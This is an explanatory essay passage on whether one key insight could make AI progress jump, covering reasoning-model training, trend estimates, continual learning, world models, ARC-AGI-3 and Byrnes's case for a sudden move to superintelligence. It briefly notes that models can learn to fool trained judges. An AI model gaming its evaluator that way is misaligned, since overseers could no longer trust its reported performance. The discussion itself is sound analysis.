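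## Was training models to reason such an insight?

Unlike the transformer, reasoning models arrived when large computers were already available. OpenAI had trained GPT-4 with about 2 × 10²⁵ operations by early 2023, so it could immediately try a new kind of training on a very capable system. In September 2024 it released o1-preview, the first reasoning model, which had learned by reinforcement learning to work through a problem in text before answering. If one idea can make AI jump when everything else is ready, this was a good opportunity for that to happen. Whether training models to reason counts as a key insight depends on how new the idea was, how much AI improved when it arrived, how much extra compute would have been needed for the same gain without it, and whether another method could have done the same.

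### How the training works

OpenAI has published little about how it trained o1, but the Chinese company DeepSeek described a similar method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The training starts with a model that has already learned to predict text, and repeats four steps:

1. The model writes 16 separate attempts at the same problem. It picks its words partly at random, so the attempts differ.
2. A simple program checks each final answer, by comparing it with the known solution to a maths problem or by running code on test cases. A correct attempt scores 1 and an incorrect one scores 0.
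3. The program works out how much better or worse each attempt did than the rest of the group.
4. The training adjusts the model's parameters so that the tokens in the better attempts become more likely and those in the worse attempts become less likely.

The third step produces a number called the group-relative advantage:

A = (score − average score of the group)/standard deviation of the group

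Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are correct. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433. Each correct attempt gets (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = 1.73, and each incorrect one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58.

| Correct attempts out of 16 | Advantage if correct | Advantage if incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | 0.26 | −3.87 |

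A rare success therefore has a strong effect on the model. If all 16 attempts succeed or all 16 fail, they have the same score, and the model learns nothing from that problem.

The program checks the answer but not the reasoning. Every token in a correct attempt gets the same credit, even if it was part of a mistake the model later corrected. But helpful habits, such as checking a result, appear more often in correct attempts, so training on many problems makes them more common.

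DeepSeek first used this method alone, without showing the model any examples of good reasoning, and called the result R1-Zero. The model wrote about 5.3 million attempts over 10,400 rounds of 32 problems each. Its score on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school maths competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers also grew much longer, and it increasingly checked its work and tried alternative approaches. Some of the improvement came in a jump at round 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an attempt.

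### The idea before o1

In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues at Google found that a language model does better at maths if its prompt includes examples with the working written out. This *chain-of-thought prompting* raised PaLM's score on a set of school maths problems from 18% to 57%. Takeshi Kojima and colleagues then got large gains from other models by adding only "Let's think step by step" to the prompt. Neither method changed the models, so they must already have had some of the ability.

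That same year, Eric Zelikman and colleagues trained a model on its own reasoning in *STaR* (short for "Self-Taught Reasoner"). They had it write out its reasoning for many problems, kept the attempts that reached the right answer, trained the original model on them, and repeated the process. When the model failed, they told it the answer and asked for reasoning that led there. On common-sense questions, their 6-billion-parameter model did about as well as a version of GPT-3 thirty times larger, but it got only about 11% of school maths problems right.

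In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI tested a more detailed form of feedback called *process supervision*. People labelled about 800,000 individual reasoning steps, and the researchers used these labels to train a second model to judge each step. Using this judge to choose among many attempts solved 78% of a sample of competition maths problems, compared with 72% for a judge trained only on final answers. This made detailed human feedback look important, but DeepSeek later did without it, and avoided trained judges for reasoning problems because a model can learn to fool them.

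DeepSeek published its group-relative method in February 2024, seven months before o1-preview. The method raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on competition maths problems from 46.8% to 51.7%, a useful but modest gain. R1-Zero used the same basic method on a far larger model and let it write much longer attempts.

The idea was therefore less new than it seemed to the public in September 2024. The main discovery was how well a simple version could work on a strong enough model. A cruder version had existed for more than two years, as Christiano would expect, but its maths results gave little indication of how well the later one would do.

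### Scores before and after

| Test | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 9% | 45% | 74% | 78% | 80% |
| GPQA Diamond | 51% | 73% | 77% | 76% | 72% |
| Codeforces rating | 808 | 1,258 | 1,673 | 1,444 | 2,029 |

GPQA Diamond is a set of very difficult multiple-choice science questions, and Codeforces is a website for programming contests. GPT-4o isn't a reasoning model. Its figures and those for the two versions of o1 come from OpenAI's announcement, *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024). Each company ran its own tests, so small differences between the OpenAI and DeepSeek models mean little.

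R1-Zero was good at maths, but its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between Chinese and English. To make the finished R1, DeepSeek first trained the model on thousands of readable, conversational examples, and its AIME score fell to 59%. Further stages of training brought it back to about 80%. They also raised the model's score on ArenaHard, a test of how well it responds to users' requests, to 92.3%, compared with 53.6% for R1-Zero. One simple method produced most of the reasoning ability, but making a good general assistant took several more steps.

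### How far ahead of the trend was o1?

A few maths and science tests can make a change look more general than it is. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many tests into one score. In a table that Epoch AI published in 2026, GPT-4 scores 125.8 (March 2023), Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130.0 (June 2024) and o1-preview 135.9 (September 2024).

The index rose by 4.2 points in the fifteen months between the first two models, or about 3.3 points a year. At that rate, the next 5.9 points would have taken 1.8 years. They took less than three months, so o1-preview was about 1.5 years ahead of the trend. By the same calculation, the full version of o1, which scored 142.7 in December, was 3.4 years ahead.

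These figures depend heavily on where the earlier trend starts. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* includes a score for GPT-3.5, from March 2022, which makes the estimate of earlier progress faster and the jump smaller. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* estimates about 8 points a year before April 2024, but warns that scores from before 2023 are very uncertain.

| Earlier trend | Points a year | Lead of o1-preview | Lead of o1 |
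|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.3 | 1.5 years | 3.4 years |
| GPT-3.5 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5.0 | 0.8 years | 2.0 years |
| Epoch AI's rate before April 2024 | 8 | 0.5 years | 1.1 years |
| Claude 3 Opus (February 2024) to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.4 | 0.3 years | 0.6 years |

The slowest trend probably exaggerates the jump. It starts from GPT-4, which was far ahead of other models and led the index for about a year, longer than any model since, so the progress that followed looks slow. The fastest trend probably understates the jump, because it covers less than four months. None of these trends puts either version of o1 anywhere near ten years ahead, the size of jump that AI Impacts treats as large.

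The scores are also uncertain. Epoch AI gives ranges of 132 to 142 for o1-preview and 127 to 137 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which overlap. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* compares the index with IQ and points out that the size of one point depends on the statistical model's assumptions. A ten-point rise at the bottom of the scale needn't be the same amount of progress as a ten-point rise at the top, so any conversion into years is rather shaky.

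### A faster trend, with several possible causes

The change in speed may matter more than the initial jump. According to Epoch AI, the best score on the index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested several kinds of curve on four measures of progress. On three of them, the best fit was one line for reasoning models and another for the rest, with a single jump between them and progress two to three times as fast afterwards.

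One of those three measures is the time horizon developed by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives horizons of about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. The horizon had doubled about every 196 days over the whole period since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024. Over a year, the first rate would multiply the horizon by less than four and the second by about seventeen.

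METR later corrected its method, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. It also warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and the best models reached that limit in 2026. This makes it hard to tell from the measure whether the pace of progress has changed again with the newest systems.

It is hard to tell how much of this acceleration came from reasoning training. Over the same few months, companies used more reinforcement learning generally and more compute for each answer, and had models write out their reasoning. They also greatly scaled up the new training. The Decoder's *Compute scaling drives reasoning model gains but cannot last forever* reports that, according to OpenAI, o3 used ten times as much compute for reasoning training as its predecessor, o1. A better score for o3 therefore reflects both the original idea and the extra compute.

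The dates don't fit perfectly either. Epoch AI estimates that progress on its index accelerated in April 2024, five months before o1-preview, and that growth in METR's time horizons accelerated in October. Non-reasoning models were already improving quickly, with their best score on the index rising from 126.5 in February 2024 to 134.3 in October, a rate of about 12 points a year. OpenAI may have been using parts of the new method privately before September, but that can't explain the rapid progress at other companies.

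Two measures that speed up together may share the same fault, because companies choose what to train their models on and researchers choose tests partly by what current models can nearly do. The fourth measure in Epoch AI's study, based on a set of unusual machine-learning tasks called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts at each task and can't use outside tools, a setting that companies haven't concentrated on in training. There was only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so the study could easily have missed an acceleration. Still, the three measures that did speed up mostly involve maths and programming, where a computer can check the answer.

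### What the idea was worth in compute

In August 2025, Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimated the compute-equivalent gain from training models to reason. It fitted a curve to the compute and test scores of OpenAI's ordinary GPT models, and used it to calculate that GPT-4o would have needed about nine times as much compute to match o1 on GPQA Diamond. Other tests and models, including two versions of Claude, gave results from 1 to 100 times, with a central estimate of about 10.

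Roughly half of this gain came from the training and half from letting the model think for longer when it answers, or about threefold from each, since separate gains multiply. Thinking for longer takes more computation for every answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and turning on its extended thinking multiplied its output by another 10 to 20.

If training compute grows fourfold a year, a tenfold gain equals about 1.7 years of growth and a hundredfold gain equals 3.3 years. The 1.7-year figure is close to the first estimate from the index, though the two aren't fully independent because both rely on tests. Epoch AI says the gain was plausibly larger than the transformer's on these tests, but Gundlach and colleagues estimate a far higher gain for the transformer at modern scale, 352-fold. Their figure is based on prediction error instead of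 test scores, so it isn't clear which idea helped more.

The gain also varied widely between tasks. About 10% of the tests that Epoch AI examined showed essentially no improvement, including one in which the model guesses where someone took a photo. OpenAI reportedly found that o1-preview was hardly better than GPT-4o at personal writing. Most tests have short answers that are easy to check, so they probably make reasoning training look more useful than it is for work in general.

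Training a model to reason took much less compute than making the original model. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* reports an estimate that DeepSeek used about 6 × 10²³ operations on reinforcement learning for R1, around 20% of the compute used to train its base model. The estimate assumes that R1 generated about 2 trillion tokens during this training. DeepSeek's published settings suggest that R1-Zero generated at most 0.21 trillion tokens, even if every attempt reached the maximum length, which would bring the share down to about 2%. R1 went through additional rounds of training, so its share was higher.

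Reasoning training used so little of companies' compute at first that they could increase it tenfold without building a data centre ten times larger. This overhang is probably one reason why progress was so fast in the first year. But it is temporary, because once reasoning training uses as much compute as the rest of a model's training, it can grow only as fast as the company's total compute.

### Could companies have managed without it?

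For a while, ordinary scaling nearly matched the gains from reasoning training. GPT-4.5, a non-reasoning model from February 2025, used an estimated 18 times as much compute as GPT-4 and scored 137.6 on the index, slightly above o1-preview but five points below the full o1. If non-reasoning models had kept improving by 6 points a year, they would have reached o1's score about ten months after GPT-4.5. Companies moved their effort to reasoning models, so nobody knows whether that would have happened or what it would have cost.

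The exact algorithm seems easy to replace. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared six versions of the training and found only small differences. Competitors also caught up quickly without instructions from OpenAI. Google released a reasoning model in December 2024, and DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, four months after o1-preview. R1 scored higher on the index than o1-preview.

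DeepSeek may have had indirect help. It says the web pages used to train its base model included many answers written by OpenAI's models, but that it didn't add them deliberately. But the speed of the copying also suggests that several companies, not just one, could already have found the idea.

A capable base model and a reliable way to check answers are harder to do without. STaR used much of the right method in 2022 but had little success on maths with a small model. DeepSeek says large-scale reinforcement learning remains an open problem for tasks such as writing, because no simple program can evaluate the result.

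### Did the training create new abilities?

Yue and colleagues asked whether reinforcement learning teaches a model to solve new problems or makes it more reliable at problems it could already solve. They gave models many attempts at each problem and used a measure called pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts succeeds.

Suppose a base model has a 20% chance of solving problem A on each attempt and a 2% chance of solving problem B. After training, its chance rises to 90% on A but falls to zero on B. With a single attempt at each, the base model's average success rate is 11% and the trained model's is 45%. With 256 attempts at each, the base model will almost certainly solve both, while the trained model can solve only A.

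The real results showed a similar pattern. The trained models did better with one attempt, but with tens or hundreds of attempts the base models caught up and then overtook them in maths, programming and problems with images. On one maths test, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems than its trained version after 128 attempts. DeepSeek's researchers had noticed in early 2024 that their method made correct answers more frequent without increasing the range of problems the model could solve.

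Lucky guesses could explain some of this. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right answer 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the successful attempts on the hardest problems. The base model produced at least one correct line of reasoning for 24 of the 25 hardest solvable problems in one set of school maths questions. Guessing is also very unlikely to explain the programming results, because a program has to pass every test.

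*Spurious Rewards* (2025), by Rulin Shao and colleagues, provides even more surprising evidence that some of the ability was already there. They trained a maths model from Alibaba's Qwen family while rewarding it at random. Its score on a standard test still rose by 21 percentage points, compared with 29 when it was rewarded for correct answers. Random rewards mostly failed to improve models from other families. Many studies in this dispute, including much of Yue and colleagues' work, use Qwen models, so their results may not apply to every model.

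Other researchers replied that the training had been too short. For *ProRL* (2025), Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on maths, programming, science and logic puzzles. On some tasks, the trained model succeeded where the base model failed however many attempts it was given. The gains were largest where the base model had been weakest, but the older pattern remained on some maths tests. One of the programming models that Yue and colleagues studied had trained for only 832 steps, compared with 10,400 for R1-Zero. Yue and colleagues themselves suggest that longer training and more interaction with an environment might produce new abilities.

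The difference between a new ability and a more reliable old one is also unclear, because gains at each step multiply over a long problem. If training raises a model's success rate from 50% to 95% per step, its chance of solving a 40-step problem rises from about one in a trillion to 13%. Nobody could have used the model to solve the problem before, even though it arguably already had every skill it needed.

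In the key insight argument, a hidden ability is another kind of overhang. DeepSeek concludes that models trained only to predict text already have substantial potential for complex reasoning, and that reinforcement learning brings it out. If so, the second half of 2024 resembled the situation the argument describes, in which a simple method suddenly makes better use of something companies already have. The resulting jump was equal to a few years of progress at most, and it leaves less unused ability for the next such method to bring out.

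Going beyond the base model is harder because training needs at least one success to learn from. If a model solves a problem once in 100 attempts, a group of 16 attempts has a 15% chance of including a success. At once in 10,000, the chance is only 0.16%. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a curriculum can take a model past this limit. A curriculum generally starts with problems the model can sometimes solve and moves on to harder ones as it improves. If this works well, reinforcement learning could create abilities the base model never had, but each would depend on the ones before it, and developers would see them arrive one at a time.

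## Is a decisive ingredient still missing today?

Now that companies train models to reason, people looking for a missing idea mostly point to three abilities that this training doesn't obviously supply: learning on the job, learning from few examples, and understanding the physical world.

Someone who thinks one of these is missing needn't expect a jump. Several may be missing, and then no single discovery would supply them all. Even if only one is missing, people may find a crude version first and spend years improving it.

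### Learning on the job

Language models don't yet do *continual learning*, which means gaining lasting knowledge and skills while in use without losing old ones. Developers stop adjusting a model's parameters before they release it, so the model can use whatever is in the current conversation but afterwards keeps only written notes.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) calls language models' inability to retain what they learn from use "a huge huge problem". He had spent over a hundred hours trying to get them to tidy transcripts and pick clips for his show, and rated them five out of ten at these tasks. His human editors became very good by noticing small things and adjusting their work, but a model that had learned his taste over four paragraphs lost it when the session ended. He compares writing better prompts to teaching the saxophone by letting each student try once, then giving the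 next student written notes on what went wrong. He thought if AI progress stopped in 2025, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear.

In 2025, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed a definition of AGI that divides intelligence into ten equally weighted abilities. *Continual Learning* reports that present systems score about zero on one of them, storing long-term memories. How much this matters depends on how one combines the scores. A system that scores 100% on nine abilities and zero on the tenth has an average of 90%, but its geometric mean (the tenth root of the product of the scores) is zero. The choice between the two reflects an old disagreement about whether the parts of a mind add or multiply, and one critic of the definition has objected to the simple average.

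Memory is also just one part of continual learning. A home robot that can look up which plants it watered last week has a memory, but it learns continually only if it gets better at looking after plants.

### Why networks forget

The obvious solution is to keep training the model after its release. The difficulty is *catastrophic forgetting*, in which training a network on something new destroys what it learned before.

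A network with two parameters shows how learning a new task can damage performance on an old one. Suppose its output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. In the first task, the input (1, 1) should give 2, and the network has learned w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 1. In the second task, the input (1, 0) should give 3. Training on the second task changes only w₁, because x₂ is zero, and it stops when w₁ reaches 3. The network now gives 4 on the first task instead of 2. Setting w₁ to 3 and w₂ to −1 would have solved both tasks, but training on the second task alone leaves w₂ at 1.

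Mixing old examples with the new ones would lead the network to that solution, and developers do this when they update large models. But they have to keep the old data and train on some of it again.

Another common method is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small addition to them. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 parameters, it trains two thin tables whose product has the same shape. If each is 8 entries wide, LoRA trains about 65,500 parameters instead of 16.8 million. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* compares this to putting sticky notes in a cookbook, which works for small changes but would be a poor way to turn the cookbook into a motorcycle repair manual.

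Jessy Lin and colleagues tested a newer method in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025). Their model contains a very large table of memory slots and uses only a few of them for each token. To teach it a fact, the researchers change only the slots that the fact uses much more than ordinary text does. They compared this method with ordinary training and LoRA by teaching the model new facts and then testing it on unrelated questions. Its score on those questions fell by 89% after ordinary training, 71% after LoRA and 11% after the new method, although it learned the new facts equally well with the new method.

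That is a large improvement, but the model was small, and learning trivia is much easier than learning a job. Richard Zemel, who leads research on the problem at Columbia University, says in Young (2026), *What AI Still Doesn't Know*, that making a system more adaptable can make it less stable.

Google has proposed a bigger change to the design of models, called Nested Learning. Some of a network's parameters change quickly in response to new information, while others change slowly and preserve what it has already learned. A model built this way, HOPE, did better than standard transformers on several tests. But the tests didn't measure whether HOPE could acquire new skills in real settings, and the largest version had 1.3 billion parameters. Bing Liu, who co-wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the publication Transformer that the idea wasn't new and probably just made the model forget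 a little less. Even the lead researcher, Ali Behrouz, doubted that the method was enough.

### Can notes and retraining do the job?

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, thinks AI may not need continual learning. He told Patel in February 2026 that training already gives models far broader knowledge than any person has, and that learning within a conversation is a weaker, shorter version of how people learn on the job. He thinks the two together may be enough for what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center". He also saw a good chance of solving continual learning within a year or two. His colleague Sholto Douglas had predicted a satisfying solution during 2026, but in August Patel still described it as being in the future.

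Amodei's best evidence comes from programming. He said that customers seldom complain about Claude's lack of experience at their company, because it can read the whole codebase and learn in minutes what might take a new employee months. Patel replied that programming is unusual because so much of the necessary knowledge is written down. He gave the example of his video editors, since no file contains everything they have learned about his audience.

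One of Amodei's proposals is to give models longer contexts. A million tokens is about 750,000 words, which takes 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Six months of eight-hour workdays at that rate is about 20 million tokens. With ordinary attention, a context 20 times as long needs 400 times as many comparisons, and the computer also has to store intermediate results for every token. Amodei considers this an engineering problem rather than a research problem. Patel pointed out that models often get worse when their contexts are very long, and Amodei answered that this can happen when developers train them on shorter ones.

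Frequent retraining is another possibility. One of the people behind *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, wrote in a comment on Patel's essay that companies could retrain their models every week and eventually every day, using more and more data from real work. This would be a clumsy form of continual learning, and researchers could later replace it with something better.

A reader of Patel's next essay, *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, made a similar argument about groups of AI systems. If a model needs a thousand times as much experience as a person, but ten thousand copies gather it at once, together they learn ten times as fast as one person. This works for jobs that many copies can practise separately. The reader acknowledged that it wouldn't work for learning to win a war, because a thousand copies can't each be sent to a different war.

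In the same essay, Patel argued that AI companies' behaviour shows how far they are from a general learner. They pay to train models to use web browsers and Excel, which would be pointless if the models could soon pick up such skills at work. But teaching a common skill once can be cheaper than having every copy learn it separately, so the spending is weaker evidence than he suggests. He is more convincing about skills that belong to one workplace. A biologist told him that her work included judging whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell. An AI researcher replied that it would be easy to train a model to do that. Patel argues that her job contains hundreds of such small tasks, and nobody wants to build a training programme for each one.

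Patel also cited AI companies' revenue, which he put at about a ten-thousandth of what knowledge workers earn. That gap has narrowed quickly, even without continual learning. Reuters reported in August 2026, citing an unnamed source, that Anthropic's annualised revenue alone had passed $65 billion.

### Learning from few examples

Ilya Sutskever, who left OpenAI and founded Safe Superintelligence, thinks the most basic problem is that models generalise much worse than people. In Patel's 2025 interview *Ilya Sutskever*, he describes asking a model to fix a bug. The model introduces a second bug, and when the user complains, it apologises and brings back the first. Yet the same model can do very well on difficult programming tests.

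He compares models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique. Another student practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career. He says models are like the first student partly because companies design training to raise the models' test scores.

People learn from less data than AI systems do. Someone who hears 20,000 words a day for 20 years hears about 150 million words. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on more than 15 trillion tokens, roughly 100,000 times as many. Waymo's driving system has covered over 200 million miles on real roads, while a Florida teenager can take a driving test after 50 supervised hours.

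Evolution may explain part of the difference, because it has had hundreds of millions of years to prepare animals for seeing and moving. Sutskever accepts this explanation for driving but not for mathematics or programming, which are too recent. He concludes that people probably have a better general way of learning. Yudkowsky similarly argues that natural selection never prepared anyone to build a nuclear power plant. The weakness in both arguments is that a student of mathematics has years of other experience to build on and a brain that evolution shaped for related tasks. Amodei instead compares a model's training with something between human evolution and a human lifetime, which makes the amount of data look less absurd.

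Sutskever says he has ideas about the missing "machine learning principle" but can't discuss them, because companies no longer share such ideas freely. So outsiders can't judge whether he has one simple principle or a long research programme. He also has a commercial reason to believe in such a principle, since his company had raised $3 billion for this kind of research.

Sutskever does discuss one idea, the *value function*, which estimates during a task how well things are going. A chess player who loses a queen knows that something has gone wrong long before the game ends. In the simple training method used for R1, by contrast, a model learns nothing from an attempt until it has produced an answer. But Sutskever thinks a value function would mainly save computation, and that anything possible with one is also possible without it, just more slowly, so by his account it isn't the key insight.

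Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, gave a different reply in the comments on Patel's 2025 essay. He thinks people learn on the job mostly by noticing whether something went well and adjusting, which is roughly how reinforcement learning works. AI systems are worse at judging their own work and learn less from each attempt, but he considers these to be differences of degree, and both are shrinking. If he is right, no single missing discovery explains the gap between current systems and human learning.

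### Models of the physical world

A *world model* is an internal model of how the world works that lets a system predict the results of its actions. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has long argued that language models can't learn a good enough world model from text. His company, AMI Labs, has raised over $1 billion to build an alternative based on a design called JEPA (Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture).

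A system that predicts video pixel by pixel has to predict how every leaf on a tree will move. JEPA is meant to avoid this. One network, the encoder, turns the current scene into a list of numbers, and a second network predicts the list for the scene a moment later. Training reduces the difference between this prediction and the list that the encoder produces from the real later scene. Because the system never has to reproduce the pixels, the lists can leave out details like the movement of leaves. The designers have to prevent the encoder from producing the same list for every scene, which would make the predictions perfect but useless.

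A robot can plan by testing many possible actions in the model and choosing the ones that should bring it closest to its goal. Meta tested this in 2025 with V-JEPA 2, which was trained on over a million hours of video and then on less than 62 hours of robot recordings. Robots using it could pick up unfamiliar objects and put them down in new places, succeeding about 65% to 80% of the time. This is good evidence that learning from video can reduce the practice a robot needs, but moving objects is still far from general intelligence.

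Many companies build another kind of world model, which generates realistic video that a user can move around in. According to Transformer, the worlds that Google's Genie 3 creates last only a few minutes and allow few actions beyond walking and jumping. World Labs, which makes a similar system, says that without a deeper understanding of physics, such models show "what a viewer would see, not what is".

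There is evidence that text prediction can also produce a world model. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a board. They found a representation of the board inside the network, and when they altered this representation, the network's predicted moves changed to match.

Keyon Vafa and colleagues got a less encouraging result in 2024, when they trained transformers on taxi directions in New York. One model became almost perfect at giving valid turns, but the map they reconstructed from its answers contained impossible streets. When they closed 1% of the real streets, forcing the model to find detours, its accuracy fell to 67%. A system can therefore make good predictions with a bad model of the world, and people may not find out until conditions change.

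### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small visual games that tests how well a system can learn something unfamiliar. The player isn't told the rules or the goal and has to work out both by trying actions and watching what happens. Each game has several levels, and later levels add new objects or rules to what the player has already learned.

*VISTA* (2026), a paper about a tool for playing these games, explains the scoring. A system gets full credit for a level if it takes as many actions as first-time human players, up to 115% if it takes fewer, and partial credit if it takes more. It gets no credit for an unfinished level, and later levels count for more.

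In March 2026, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced the full version of a test made up of games. People found the games easy, but the best AI models at the time scored about 0.5%. The test's designers didn't think one new ability would be enough. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) lists five: exploration, planning, memory, choosing goals and alignment.

Scores then rose very fast. They also depended on the *harness*, the software that passes information between a model and the game and determines what the model can keep from earlier steps.

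| Model | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Best model at release, March 2026 | Standard | About 0.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | 7.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Standard | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, reasoning turned off | Provider Adapter | 96.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, high reasoning | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

In between, in July, Claude Opus 5 scored about 30%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that in the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories, so the model can build on its earlier work.

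No single idea explains this rise. On the Standard harness, Astra scored eight times as high as Sol. ARC Prize compares finished models, so its results can't show how much of the gap came from size, data or new training methods. Separately, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that two changes to the harness, keeping the reasoning and condensing the history, tripled Sol's scores. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level on the official harness, but Sol completed all six levels with those settings.

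The harness result is a small example of how a missing piece can make existing abilities much more useful. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Astra did better in the adapter with reasoning turned off than in the Standard harness at maximum reasoning. Where both harnesses succeeded, the adapter used 49% fewer tokens. But the missing piece was an ordinary improvement in record-keeping, and the weaker model gained much less from it in absolute terms. If Sol's official score exactly tripled, it would still be only about 23%.

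Astra's success also weakens the case for all three missing ingredients, at least in small worlds with exact rules. It learned unfamiliar games without changing its parameters, and it used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. ARC Prize observed it writing each game's mechanics as logical rules in a shorthand it invented. These rules are a kind of world model, and Astra built them without a special design like LeCun's.

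But the scoring counts a system's actions during the game, not its earlier experience. A person who has practised a thousand puzzle games will also learn the next one quickly, so the test can't fully distinguish Sutskever's two students. Companies could study the 25 public games and train their models on similar ones. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that the best AI system in a July 2025 preview of the test was a small reinforcement-learning network with no language ability, which scored 12.58%. Good results on these games don't require general intelligence. The games are also short and have fixed rules, whereas Patel's editors need months to learn what his audience likes.

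### One missing thing, or several?

Most of the people in this dispute accept only part of the key insight argument.

| Person | Is something missing? | Is it one thing? | Would finding it cause a jump? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel | Yes, continual learning | No, he expects other gaps to appear | Only if a complete solution came out of nowhere, which he doesn't expect |
| Sutskever | Yes, better generalisation | Possibly one principle | Perhaps very rapid economic growth, but with a gradual release |
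| LeCun | Yes, world models and a way to act and learn with them | No | No, he expects gradual progress |
| Demis Hassabis | About a 50% chance | One or two big ideas | He gives no prediction of a jump |
| Amodei | Perhaps not | Not applicable | No, he expects fast but smooth progress |

Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, says existing techniques might reach AGI with some innovation, but he sees about an even chance that "one or two big ideas" are still missing. Of these five, he comes closest to the argument's first two premises. Yet in early 2025 he listed several missing abilities, including long-term memory, planning at several levels of detail, and inventing new scientific hypotheses. One idea might supply them all, but he didn't claim it would.

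LeCun, one of the best-known critics of language models, thinks they lack something essential, but he rejects the argument's conclusion that general AI will arrive in a sudden jump. In 2024 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AGI won't be an event, and that nobody will discover its secret and then switch on a machine that has it.

Patel's position is less settled. In June 2025 he expected a "huge discontinuity" in the value of models once somebody solved continual learning, because copies of one model could learn every job in the economy and combine what they learned. But he also expected companies to release a broken early version first, which would give plenty of warning. In December he compared continual learning to learning from examples in a prompt, which GPT-3 demonstrated in 2020 and researchers have been improving since. He thought human-level continual learning might take another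 5 to 10 years, and that rivals would soon copy the first company to make progress. He also predicted that after major progress on continual learning, he would find that AI still needed other advances.

Patel's view of the competition has since changed somewhat. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (August 2026), he expects the best model to attract the most difficult work, learn the most from it, and get further ahead. That could give one company a lasting lead even if the technique improves gradually.

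*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* comes closer to the full argument. Models have enormous knowledge from training and can hold hundreds of pages in a conversation, but they can't add what they learn in the conversation to that lasting knowledge. If recent methods for changing a model's parameters work at large scale, and no other major obstacle appears, the path to AGI could be shorter than people expect. The second condition is a big assumption, because it means that only one thing is missing.

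Greenblatt's comment shows how large such an overhang might be. He estimates the computation in a human lifetime at perhaps 3 × 10²³ operations and expects training runs to reach 10²⁷ soon, over 3,000 times as many. If somebody found a method that learned as well as the best people with the same data and computation, companies could immediately use it to build systems far beyond human ability. All four premises of the key insight argument would then be close to true.

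But he doubts that it will happen that way. The first method to learn so efficiently might need far more computation per example than a brain does, which would shrink or eliminate the overhang. Sutskever sees a further delay because he imagines a superintelligence as a brilliant 15-year-old who still has to learn each job, with some trial and error. Greenblatt expects AI systems to make up for inefficient learning with more data, more computation and a collection of tricks. He thinks they will probably automate AI research before they can learn from experience as efficiently as the best people.

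## Could a new paradigm go from irrelevant to superintelligent in one step?

Steven Byrnes, the safety researcher whose argument builds on the uniformity of the cortex, expects something very close to the sudden discovery that Greenblatt doubts. His *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) is the fullest recent defence of the key insight argument. He predicts that a new *paradigm*, a family of AI methods with its own basic way of learning, will go from obscurity to superintelligence (AI far better than the best people at almost all intellectual work) in at most two years, and possibly in a single training run.

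### Byrnes's case

Byrnes starts from the fact that no AI system in 2025 could write a business plan, found a company and grow it to a billion dollars a year in revenue without human help. People do such things without guidance from anything smarter, so some algorithm can do them. He believes language models will never be that algorithm, whatever companies add to them, but he doesn't argue for this in the essay.

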